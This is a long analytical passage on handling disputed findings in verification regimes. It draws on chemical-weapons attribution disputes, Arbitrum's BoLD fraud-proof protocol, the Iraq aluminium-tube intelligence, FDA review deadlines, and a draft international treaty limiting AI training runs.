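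One early sign for outsiders was whether the accused government would let others test its explanation. By 1986 the Soviet government had turned down Meselson's requests to investigate in Sverdlovsk. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the government could easily have cleared itself, since the victims' addresses alone would have been strong evidence against a plume. It might still have refused in order to hide legitimate military work next door, so the refusal was a warning, not proof. In Syria, Russia insisted that a proper inquiry must visit Khan Shaykhun, but neither Russia nor Syria cooperated when the OPCW's attribution team investigated Douma, which the Syrian government controlled.

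Contradictory explanations were another visible sign of manufactured disagreement. Within weeks of the Salisbury poisoning, Russia was publicly offering explanations that contradicted one another, whereas an honest investigator usually drops one before taking up the next. A consistent story proves little, however, because the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk stayed much the same for ten years and was false throughout.

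Whelan and Henderson behaved differently from the accused governments. Both pressed their views inside the OPCW before the documents became public, and Whelan protested against a rewritten draft in June 2018, ten months before Russia sent its critique. They also had careers to lose. This suggests they were sincere, though not that they were right, and a planted inspector could behave the same way. Outsiders could not see any of this at first. WikiLeaks released the first of the internal emails on 23 November 2019, and al-bab (2019) interpreted the exchanges as normal internal discussion. If the OPCW had published the disagreement earlier, with its reasons for overruling the dissenters, governments could have judged the two men's arguments before Russia adopted them.

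## Limiting repeated challenges: a dispute protocol for blockchains

Nobody can rerun the attack on Douma to see whether the two dissenting inspectors were right, but anyone with a program and its inputs can rerun a computation and should get the same answer. A dispute about a computation should therefore be short. However, engineers who build financial software have found that a patient opponent can prolong the dispute by challenging repeatedly, and they have designed procedures that cap the total delay.

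### Claims that stand unless someone objects

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can change it or shut it down. Ethereum, one of the largest, is slow and expensive to use. Offchain Labs developed Arbitrum One, which processes transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum and reports the results to it. People move money from Ethereum into Arbitrum One and withdraw it later. In October 2024 Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion.

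About once an hour, somebody posts a claim on Ethereum about the state of Arbitrum One after the latest transactions. Anyone who runs the software can check the claim, but repeating all the work would be too much for Ethereum's own computers. So if nobody objects within about a week, the claim becomes final and people can withdraw money based on it. If somebody objects, people must wait until the dispute ends to withdraw.

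To post a claim, a party must put down a deposit, which it loses if the claim is false. Some attackers will accept that loss. Ed Felten (2022), in *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, describes attackers who only want to stop any result from becoming final, so that everyone else's money stays where it is. They do not expect a false result to win.

### Halving the computation

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute procedure that Arbitrum introduced in 2020. The two sides agree on the starting point and the program, but disagree about the result after, say, a trillion steps. The defender of the claim must give the state of the computation after half a trillion steps. The challenger then says which half contains the error, and the defender splits that half in the same way. After 40 halvings, a single step remains. Ethereum can check that step with little computation,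 and the side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

Each side has a "chess clock" that runs only during its turn, and a side loses if its clock reaches zero. The clock covers all of a side's moves together, because a separate limit for each move would let a staller use the whole limit every time. With a limit of one day per move, each side could take 40 days over 40 rounds.

Both clocks start with the same amount of time, called the challenge period. An honest party needs only a few hours to make its moves, but an attacker might block its messages from reaching Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that the Ethereum community thinks users would switch to a modified version of the chain within seven days of such blocking. Large systems of this kind have therefore set their periods to roughly a week, and Arbitrum now uses 6.4 days. One dispute can take two periods,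 since the dishonest side can let its own clock run out and also use up the honest side's by blocking its messages.

### Losing on purpose

An honest party with enough time on its clock always wins a dispute under this procedure. However, a dishonest party can post a *true* claim and then lose by stating a false midpoint. A defeat therefore shows that the loser played falsely, but not that its claim was false. The procedure has to give every other supporter of the claim a chance to defend it, and an attacker can fill the queue of supporters with accomplices.

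Suppose there are *N* corrupt parties. One posts a false claim, and the other *N* − 1 put their deposits on the true one. Each party can take part in only one contest at a time, and Alvarez and colleagues assume that the attacker can get its messages in first. The false claimant therefore faces its *N* − 1 accomplices before it faces anyone honest. Each accomplice takes as long as possible and loses, and then an honest party defeats the false claimant. These *N* contests last up to two challenge periods each, so the attacker gains about 2*N* periods of delay for *N* deposits. Felten's earlier post gave a rougher figure of *N* periods, though it noted that each accomplice might use up one or two.

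With periods of 6.4 days, three corrupt parties could cause a 38-day delay, longer than the 29-day training run calculated earlier. Ten could cause a 128-day delay. Adding honest parties would not help, because the false claimant still chooses whom it meets first. Letting everyone contest everyone else at once would shorten the delay, but ten honest parties facing ten corrupt ones would have to place ten deposits and fight 100 contests.

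An even earlier design, from 2018, had no upper limit on delay. It cancelled a claim whenever the claimant lost a contest, but an attacker could post a new false claim each time. As a temporary fix, Arbitrum let only a list of just over ten well-known parties post and challenge claims. This kept attackers out but let whoever wrote the list decide who could object.

### Defending the claim together

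BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) is the replacement. A party that posts a claim must now commit to the state of the computation after every step by posting a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list of states. Any midpoint it later gives must match the fingerprint, and only one will. A party that has committed to the true list can therefore no longer lose by giving a false midpoint, and it doesn't matter who supplies the matching one. If Alice posts the true claim and then goes silent, Charlie can carry on from where she stopped, even if Alice was working for the attacker. The honest parties need only one deposit on the true claim between them, and they don't need to know or trust one another.

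They can also contest every false claim at the same time. Each claim, and each piece made by halving it, has a timer that runs while no rival claim contradicts it. The first claim whose pieces' timers add up to a full challenge period wins. An opponent who stops answering therefore lets the true claim's timer run. A last-minute objection does not restart the count, because a claim keeps the time it has already spent uncontested.

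Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. An attacker can add almost no delay beyond the ordinary week without blocking messages, and blocking them for a week adds about one more week. In the deployed system, the limit is about 15 days, made up of two 6.4-day periods and a two-day grace period in which a Security Council with emergency powers can intervene (Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*). This limit applies to one claim, so an attacker willing to lose another deposit could presumably contest a later claim too.

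Arbitrum One began using BoLD on 12 February 2025, two months after a test network did. Arbitrum has published a replay of a dispute on the test network (*How BoLD bisection works*), but there seems to be no public account of one on the main network. According to the governance proposal for the change (*AIP*), none were expected, since a dishonest challenger would lose everything. It therefore seems that nobody has tested the limit against an attacker with real money at stake.

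### What a failed challenge costs

Posting a claim on Arbitrum One requires a deposit of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, or about $9.2 million at the exchange rate of October 2024. Arbitrum chose the amount by estimating the harm a delay would do. If everybody wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay on $3.4 billion would cost them about $3.3 million. Narrowing a dispute to one step takes two smaller deposits, of 555 and 79 ETH. Honest parties get all their deposits back.

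Most of the dishonest side's deposits go to the treasury of the organisation that governs Arbitrum. People who placed deposits to defend the true claim share a bounty of only 1%. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that if they received everything, an attacker could place the honest deposits as well, recover its losses, and cause the delay at almost no cost.

Few people can afford large deposits, so Arbitrum lets strangers contribute to a pool that pays out without anyone having to trust an organiser. But Arbitrum Nova, a sister system that held about $46 million when Arbitrum One held about $17 billion, still uses an approved list of participants, because deposits big enough to deter delay would have been a large share of the money on Nova, and smaller ones would have made delay cheap. Arbitrum also declines to endorse opening BoLD to everyone on other chains that adopt it (*BoLD adoption for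 Orbit chains*).

### The objection that money decides

A fixed time limit also puts pressure on the honest defenders, who have to answer every false claim within it. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a contributor to Cartesi, which builds a rival system, argues that BoLD gains speed by giving up safety. An attacker with enough money could post so many false claims that the defenders lack the computers, transaction fees or deposits to answer them all. The defenders would then run out of time and a false claim would win, which is far worse than a delay because the attacker could take other people's money.

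The problem is most serious with deposits. BoLD looks for the disputed step in three stages to keep the list of states manageable, and the later stages need new deposits. Each false claim at one stage can force the defenders to place a deposit at the next. Larger deposits at the earlier stages give the defenders an advantage, but the amounts grow quickly. If a contest costs the defenders $1,000 and they want a tenfold advantage, the three deposits must be $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. For a hundredfold advantage, the largest would be $1 billion.

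Arbitrum's figures support much of this criticism. Its economics page estimates that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when transaction fees are very high, while its FAQ gives a ratio of ten to one. Defenders would therefore need between $100 million and $155 million to repel a $1 billion attack. Arbitrum replies that the defenders get their money back and can pool it, and that everyone with funds on the chain has a reason to contribute. That is a fair answer if they can raise the money within the challenge period. The critic was funded by Cartesi and worked from a preliminary account of BoLD, but also described Cartesi's own design as quite slow.

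### Rival designs

Cartesi's design is a knockout tournament in which claims compete in pairs and each round eliminates half of them. The honest side therefore faces one opponent at a time and needs only one deposit, but the delay grows with the number of rounds. The table uses periods of 6.4 days and Alvarez and colleagues' formulas, which allow for an attacker who can block messages.

| Deposits the attacker gives up | Arbitrum's original procedure | One-stage tournament | BoLD |
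|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 days | 13 days | 13 days |
| 8 | 102 days | 32 days | 13 days |
| 30 | 384 days | 38 days | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,280 days | 51 days | 13 days |

Tournaments take much longer when they search for the disputed step in several stages. Alvarez and colleagues, who designed the competing system BoLD, calculate that a two-stage tournament could last 16 weeks with eight false claims in each bracket. Cartesi's newer version, *Dave* (2024), uses a single stage and shorter rounds. Its suggested deposit is only 3 ETH, and Shoup points out in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that an attacker could cause 42 extra hours of delay for that price, without blocking any messages. Shoup, who also helped design BoLD, accepts that Dave is much cheaper to defend.

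The right size for the deposit depends on whom the delay hurts. Shoup estimated that the 42-hour delay would cost about 200 ETH if everyone were trying to withdraw. In reply to a reader's question, he put the cost under ordinary conditions at about 1.4 ETH, which is less than Dave's deposit. Delaying a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH would cause a loss of about 24 ETH, and there had recently been a couple of withdrawals that large. An attacker can choose when to cause the delay, so a deposit that seems excessive on an average day can still be too small.

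Shoup prefers to have the defender answer a challenge with one mathematical proof that the whole claim is correct. Such proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, take a lot of computing to produce but very little to check. He estimates that each would cost no more than about 0.8 ETH. Producing one for every claim would cost up to $14 million a year, so he would do it only after a challenge, however many challengers there were. The week-long wait would remain, because an attacker could still block messages. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) warns that a dispute that one proof can settle becomes a race, in which a dishonest claimant can prepare its proof in advance because it knows before anyone else what the dispute will be about.

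Optimism, another system built on Ethereum, has used its own version since June 2024. It runs all contests at once, like BoLD, and requires larger deposits as a dispute gets closer to a single step. The Cartesi critic thinks it gives defenders no real advantage over a richer attacker. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes keeping the honest side's starting costs fixed by giving the winner of each contest part of the loser's deposit to pay for the next one. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of opponents.

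All these designs fail if nobody objects to a false claim in time. *Looking for Attention* (2025) stresses that they need at least one honest party to be watching. Checking costs money, and false claims are so rare that each party has a reason to leave the work to others.

### What a replay can settle

A treaty could use the halving procedure if its parties had deposited frozen AI verifiers. Suppose one party reports that the agreed verifier found it compliant, but another ran the same verifier on the same evidence and got "violation". The two could compare their runs, find the first step where they differ, and have a neutral machine carry out that step. Neither side could gain much by prolonging this, and the neutral machine would receive only a tiny part of the model.

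Both parties would still need the whole verifier and all the evidence to run it, so a party that wanted to keep its model secret from the other side could not use the procedure. The runs would also have to match exactly. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide, bases the protocol's soundness on the assumption that the same computation always gives the same result. AI models do not automatically meet that condition, since even a frozen model can give conflicting answers to identical inputs. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can also round them differently. The halving procedure could then find a harmless rounding difference between two honest runs and declare one party a liar. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the order of the arithmetic and any random choices, which would probably make the verifier slower.

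The same method could check a declared training run if its owner had recorded the code, data and intermediate states. But a challenger would need an enormous cluster to repeat the whole run, so it could realistically repeat only a sample.

A replay cannot show that the inputs were genuine. If a party has falsified its power readings or left a data centre off its list, every honest replay will produce the same false verdict. A replay also would not expose a verifier that its owner had tuned to be lenient, because the leniency is part of the program that everybody reruns. The delays at Parchin and in Korea happened because inspectors could not get to the evidence, not because of a disagreement about arithmetic.

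The rules on deposits are also hard to transfer. In BoLD, a party that computes correctly and keeps up with the contest never loses its deposit, so the penalty falls on people who were wrong or dishonest. In a dispute about evidence, an honest objector can lose, so a large deposit would discourage sincere dissent as well as manufactured dissent. The deposit would have to exceed what the delay is worth to the party seeking it, and Arbitrum's $9.2 million deposit is small next to the $139 million of computing that a large cluster can do in 29 days. BoLD also relies on a referee that no party can stop, unlike the WTO's Appellate Body.

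The time rules do not depend on replaying anything. Each side can have one time allowance for the whole dispute, with all objections to a finding running at the same time. The allowance can be tied to the disputed finding, so an ally who repeats an objection does not start a new clock. GATT had no such rule, so the United States could keep finding new reasons to delay the Section 337 report.

Blockchain developers have mostly used human juries to settle disputed facts. In *Accord* (2026), a client and a freelance developer who disagree about whether the work was delivered can ask three paid jurors, who risk their own deposits, to decide. The ruling becomes final if nobody appeals within 72 hours. In another system, Kleros, each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror, so three jurors become seven and then 15 (*An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full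 Version)* (2022)). Larger juries are harder to bribe, but *Accord* acknowledges that an attacker with enough money can always capture the result, either by bribing jurors or by controlling most of the deposits. It therefore tells users to bring only disputes worth less than the cheaper of these attacks. Its example is a dispute over about $2,000. A government accused of breaking an AI treaty would have far more reason to pay for an attack.

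## When haste was the error: Iraq's aluminium tubes and drug reviews

On a blockchain, a time limit does little harm because a party that has computed correctly will win if it answers in time. In a dispute over what physical evidence means, the party that is right may lose, and a rule that forces a quick decision can make that loss hard to undo. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies overruled colleagues who had correctly explained a purchase of aluminium tubes. Researchers found that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though economists on the agency's side dispute this.

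### Rockets or centrifuges

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. Iraq wanted 60,000 of them from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times' *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004). The tubes could be strong enough to serve as centrifuge rotors, which spin uranium gas at great speed to enrich it, or as the bodies of small rockets.

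The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, reconstructs the argument that followed. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. It pointed to their alloy, dimensions, cost and exact manufacturing tolerances, which in its view far exceeded what a rocket needed. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, agreed that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident.

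The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its specialists accepted that engineers could turn the tubes into rotors but thought them badly suited to it. They thought Iraq more likely wanted them for its 81-millimetre rockets, because the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. An American manufacturer also quoted the department a higher price than Iraq had negotiated, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, so Iraq was not paying extra for something special, contrary to what the CIA believed. A centrifuge plant would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, and the department's experts saw no sign that Iraq had tried to buy them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR)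 accepted the department's analysis, and the IAEA reached a similar view.

The CIA told policymakers that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". Its suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden a large enrichment programme before 1991 and had not fully declared it until 1995. But Iraq had declared the rockets five years before anyone noticed the order for tubes, so it had not made them up to explain the order. The WMD Commission observed that analysts took both supporting and contradictory facts as support for their theory, so almost nothing could disprove it. A government looking for manufactured dissent can make the same mistake if it treats every innocent explanation as further evidence of guilt.

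### The estimate of October 2002

The US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate in about three weeks because Congress wanted their joint judgment before it voted on war. They concluded with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Had Iraq restarted its programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
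| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes, on other evidence |
| INR | No | Not shown |

The Department of Energy weakened its dissent over the tubes by accepting the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's purchases of magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspected sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave little weight to the African reports, and the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger turned out to rest on forged documents. The agencies therefore split five to one on the conclusion, although two of the six had rejected the tube evidence that the other four found compelling.

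The majority was also less independent than it looked. The National Security Agency intercepts communications and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies imagery, so their agreement with the CIA probably added little new evidence about metal tubes. The CIA had itself drawn confidence from the Army's specialists. Deferring to experts would not have settled the matter either, because the government's rocket experts failed to recognise that the tubes were for rockets.

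The declassified key judgments of the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) state the Department of Energy's dissent on the tubes in one bracketed sentence, without reasons. INR's dissent takes up two paragraphs at the end. INR thought the tubes were far more likely meant for artillery rockets, citing the number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and its unusual lack of secrecy in buying them. The agencies also calculated in the estimate that a plant with 25,000 centrifuges could make enough uranium for about two weapons a year. Iraq was ordering more than twice as many tubes as such a plant would use.

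The president's summary of the estimate also included INR's view of the nuclear programme. The New York Times reported that the CIA's director, George Tenet, later said "alternative views were shared" with the administration. Readers of the secret version could therefore learn of the dispute, but they could not easily judge who had the better argument.

### Public statements and later inquiries

The public learned much less. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programmes. According to The New York Times, her staff had already heard that the government's leading nuclear experts doubted this. Officials at first spoke as if nobody disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), an American research group that publicised the dissent. The administration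 then had to admit the dissent existed, but tried to discredit the dissenters' analysis.

The CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate a week before Congress voted. The Carnegie Endowment found striking differences between this version and the secret original, and the Australian Parliament later reprinted the declassified judgments with the missing passages marked. The public version mentioned that some specialists believed the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but it did not reveal that these specialists included the government's main nuclear experts, and it omitted INR's alternative view.

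When Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes. He said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, while other experts and the Iraqis thought they were for rockets. That was accurate, but it grouped the Department of Energy's experts with the accused government.

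The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the information available before the war had already indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges or that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It also found plausible reasons for the strict specifications. Iraqi engineers wanted their rockets to fly more consistently, and with a demanding boss and no time for a proper study, they tightened some of the tolerances instead.

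The rocket explanation still had weak points. The Survey Group found that Iraq had previously made these rockets from less precise tubes, and that in the months before the war it was accepting lower-quality domestic tubes while still trying to import the better kind. Analysts therefore had some reason to doubt the rocket explanation in 2002. The WMD Commission blamed the agencies for failing to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was, not for suspecting Iraq. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments, which is compatible with some analysts' complaints that they were pressured to keep quiet in public.

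### The inspectors' request for more time

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that the tubes appeared to be for rockets, as Iraq said, but that his staff were still investigating. He asked for a few more months, which he called a "valuable investment in peace". On 7 March he reported that extensive inquiries had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. He also reported that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, said his remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March.

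An observer had reasons to suspect stalling. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and any delay helped it. Blix had complained in January that Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Its cooperation had improved while a large army gathered on its border, and the United States could not keep that army there indefinitely. France and Russia supported more inspections, but they also opposed the war, so their support was weak evidence that more time would be useful.

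The inspectors' conduct was more informative. They, not the accused government, asked for more time, and they had a specific question to answer. They could visit the factories involved, interview engineers and study purchase records, whereas in the Parchin case the IAEA waited 43 months for samples. In 39 days, ElBaradei's team went from a provisional view of the tubes to a firm one, on an issue that American agencies had argued about for nearly two years.

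Observers could also judge the risk of waiting from the accusers' own estimate. The agencies thought Iraq probably could not make a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it got enriched uranium or plutonium from abroad. In a scenario they called much less likely, it might have enough material by 2005. A few more months of inspection would therefore have added little nuclear risk. The estimate was more alarming about chemical and biological weapons, which the agencies judged Iraq already had, and nobody could be sure that a few more months would settle those claims. A fixed date for the inspectors' final report would have limited the delay in either case.

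The dissenters could not block the war, because the United States and its allies went ahead without a new Security Council resolution. This was the opposite of the Korean armistice, where two friendly inspectors could stop a finding. In Iraq a determined accuser could act on its own verdict. That is close to the rule in the earlier calculation that lets any one verifier trigger action, which produces the most false alarms.

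### Review clocks at the FDA

The FDA's reviewers have the opposite problem, because they must decide by a set date even if they are not ready. Until 1992 they had no time limits, and patients and companies complained that useful drugs took too long to reach the market. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency promises to review 90% of applications on time. The limit for most drugs was 12 months until 1997 and has been 10 since. It is six months for "priority" drugs, which may offer a significant improvement or treat conditions with no satisfactory therapy.

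A drug does not go on sale automatically if the FDA misses a deadline. The agency can refuse approval or take longer, but too many late reviews could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Both the deadlines and the extra staff must have contributed to this.

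Reviewers responded to the deadlines by approving many drugs just before them. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review. Under the six-month limit, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the limit, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either of the others. For other drugs, approvals jumped in the twelfth month under the first rule and in the tenth month after 1997. The second jump was smaller and did not clearly stand out from the months just after it, but the shift from the twelfth month to the tenth is good evidence that the deadline was responsible.

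### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared new drugs approved in the two months before their review deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many in each group the manufacturer or the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons, how many received a new *black-box warning* (a bordered label notice about serious risks), and how many lost one or more dosage forms, such as a particular tablet strength.

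They reported the differences as odds ratios. If 15% of one group of drugs has a problem, the odds are 15 to 85. If 5% of another group does, the odds are 5 to 95. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
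| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 2008 ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. Black-box warnings are more common but are a looser measure of harm because, as *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* explains, the FDA must add one when plausible evidence links a drug to a serious risk, even without proof that the drug caused it.

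The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one whose safety was in question (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but said the FDA's own records also had errors. In his revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, against 5% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, compared with the four or five expected at the lower rate. One of the drugs approved near a deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

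The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each treated, the year, the company's experience, the number of similar drugs already approved and whether the review had priority. It again found more withdrawals and black-box warnings among drugs approved near the deadline, and also more safety alerts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study left out obvious explanations and contained clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also been among the FDA officials who criticised the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend.

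The two sides disagree partly because drugs with awkward evidence take longer to review. These drugs would reach the deadline more often and might also cause more harm, even if the deadline had no effect on the reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the drugs they studied with ones approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. That comparison helps, but medicine and the detection of side effects both changed over those decades.

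Later work on a different kind of deadline supports Carpenter's general conclusion. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. No quota explains the surges, and a drug is unlikely to be riskier because its review ended near a holiday, though regulators might leave certain kinds of case until then. The study suggests that reviewers who hurry to finish make worse decisions, but it does not replicate Carpenter's work because it does not test the FDA's statutory deadlines.

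Speed and safety need not always conflict. ITIF, a research institute in Washington, makes that case in *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), using a study of newer approval methods. Faster reviews also help patients who would otherwise wait for an effective drug, a benefit that the studies of withdrawals and warnings do not measure. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines could do more good than harm overall. Their findings are a reason to give reviewers an orderly way to finish late, but not to abolish the deadlines.

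### An overruled dissent and an unfinished review

Lack of time was not the main reason the intelligence agencies misjudged the tubes. The Department of Energy had offered the right explanation long before the estimate, but the majority never had to answer the dissenters' best evidence. Another month of argument among the same people would probably have changed little, since each side held to its view even after the estimate came out.

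The FDA can make a bad decision even when no one disagrees. In data on the agency's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. Everyone might agree to approve a drug and still leave out a warning. Time pressure can also keep reviewers from voicing dissent. In a survey by the US health department's inspector general, 18% of FDA medical reviewers reported having felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations.

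### A written reply to the dissent

Before acting against a dissent, a majority can be required to state the dissenters' strongest evidence and explain in writing why it does not change the conclusion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure of this kind for staff who disagree with its decisions. In the Iraqi case, the CIA would have had to explain why tubes for a secret centrifuge had the same dimensions and alloy as those of a declared rocket. Calling the rocket a cover story would have been inadequate unless the CIA also specified what evidence would show that the tubes really were for rockets. The majority's reply should therefore include a test that could prove it wrong, and someone outside the majority should judge whether the reply answers the dissent.

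Anyone who shortens or publishes the finding should also keep the dissent and the reply with it. Some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 declaration, omitted INR's doubts about African uranium, according to the Arms Control Association. In the Douma dispute, governments would have learned from a published reply why the OPCW preferred other evidence to its first toxicologists' opinion.

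This safeguard takes little time if each dissent gets one written reply by a fixed date. A party that has manufactured a dissent would get an answer instead of another round of talks, and a sincere dissenter would have a record to cite if later evidence supported them. But the reply would give reviewers who are running out of time one more thing to write.

### Reversible first steps

A hasty decision does less damage if its first step can be undone. The FDA took such a step with ponatinib, a leukaemia drug sold as Iclusig. Sales stopped in 2013 because the drug could cause life-threatening blood clots, and resumed two months later, when the benefits to its small group of patients seemed to outweigh the risks (*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*). A wrong suspension would have hurt those patients, but only for weeks. In Iraq, inspections could have continued until a fixed date with an invasion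 still possible afterwards, but an invasion could not be undone.

A formally reversible step may be hard to reverse if nobody discovers the mistake soon. The FDA can withdraw an approved drug at any time, but the evidence against it may take years to accumulate. Among drugs for rare diseases that later had a serious safety problem, the first problem appeared after four years on average. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that, across drugs more generally, half of all new black-box warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. Reversible steps therefore protect people best when the missing evidence will arrive quickly, as it did from the inspectors in 2003.

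### Review after action

Regulators can also plan second reviews of decisions they made under pressure. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved in busy periods, where some would be reviewed again before final approval, according to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They also suggest making regulators spread approvals more evenly. Both measures would restore the time for deliberation that the deadline took away.

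Reviews after a drug goes on sale have a weaker record. *Timeliness of Postmarket Studies for New Pharmaceuticals Approved Between 2009 and 2012* (Wallach, Egilman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the FDA has increasingly judged drugs both before and after approval. In 2007 Congress gave the agency stronger powers to require studies and change labels. A study of 560 drugs found that the overall time to a first safety action did not change significantly afterwards, although some actions came earlier (AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*). The power to review a decision does not guarantee an earlier correction, so a rule would also have to set a date and name someone who must act on the result.

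After an irreversible step, a review can only help with later decisions. The Iraq Survey Group and the two American inquiries established what had gone wrong only after the invasion. The WMD Commission identified one practice that could have helped beforehand, a uniform requirement to recall reports from a source who turned out to be a fabricator. American agencies had no such requirement, so information from a known fabricator ended up in the October 2002 estimate and in Powell's speech. Under a recall rule, agencies would have to withdraw the false report and reopen every finding that relied on it, even if nobody had dissented at the time.

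## Setting deadlines, defaults and appeal limits in a draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an accused state two short deadlines for answering a charge, but sets no deadline for deciding whether the charge is true. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published this draft treaty in November 2025. They regard superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival and want governments to halt its development, possibly for decades.

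The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the run in the earlier example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Owners would have to keep any cluster with the computing power of more than 16 H100 chips at a declared and monitored site. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would track chips and check their use. An Executive Council would sit above this body, at first with only the United States and China as members.

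### A hidden cluster

Suppose the United States suspects that China is training a model on 1,000 H100-class chips at an undeclared site. The clauses would work the same way with the roles reversed. By the draft's estimates, this cluster would reach the banned 10^24 operations in 11.7 days. The researchers think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

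Under the draft treaty, Washington would raise a concern by notifying Beijing, the Director-General and the Council. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. The researchers halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation, and they think even five may be too long. About 2,300 chips could finish a banned run in five days, and 10,000 could finish one in 28 hours, before the acknowledgement was due.

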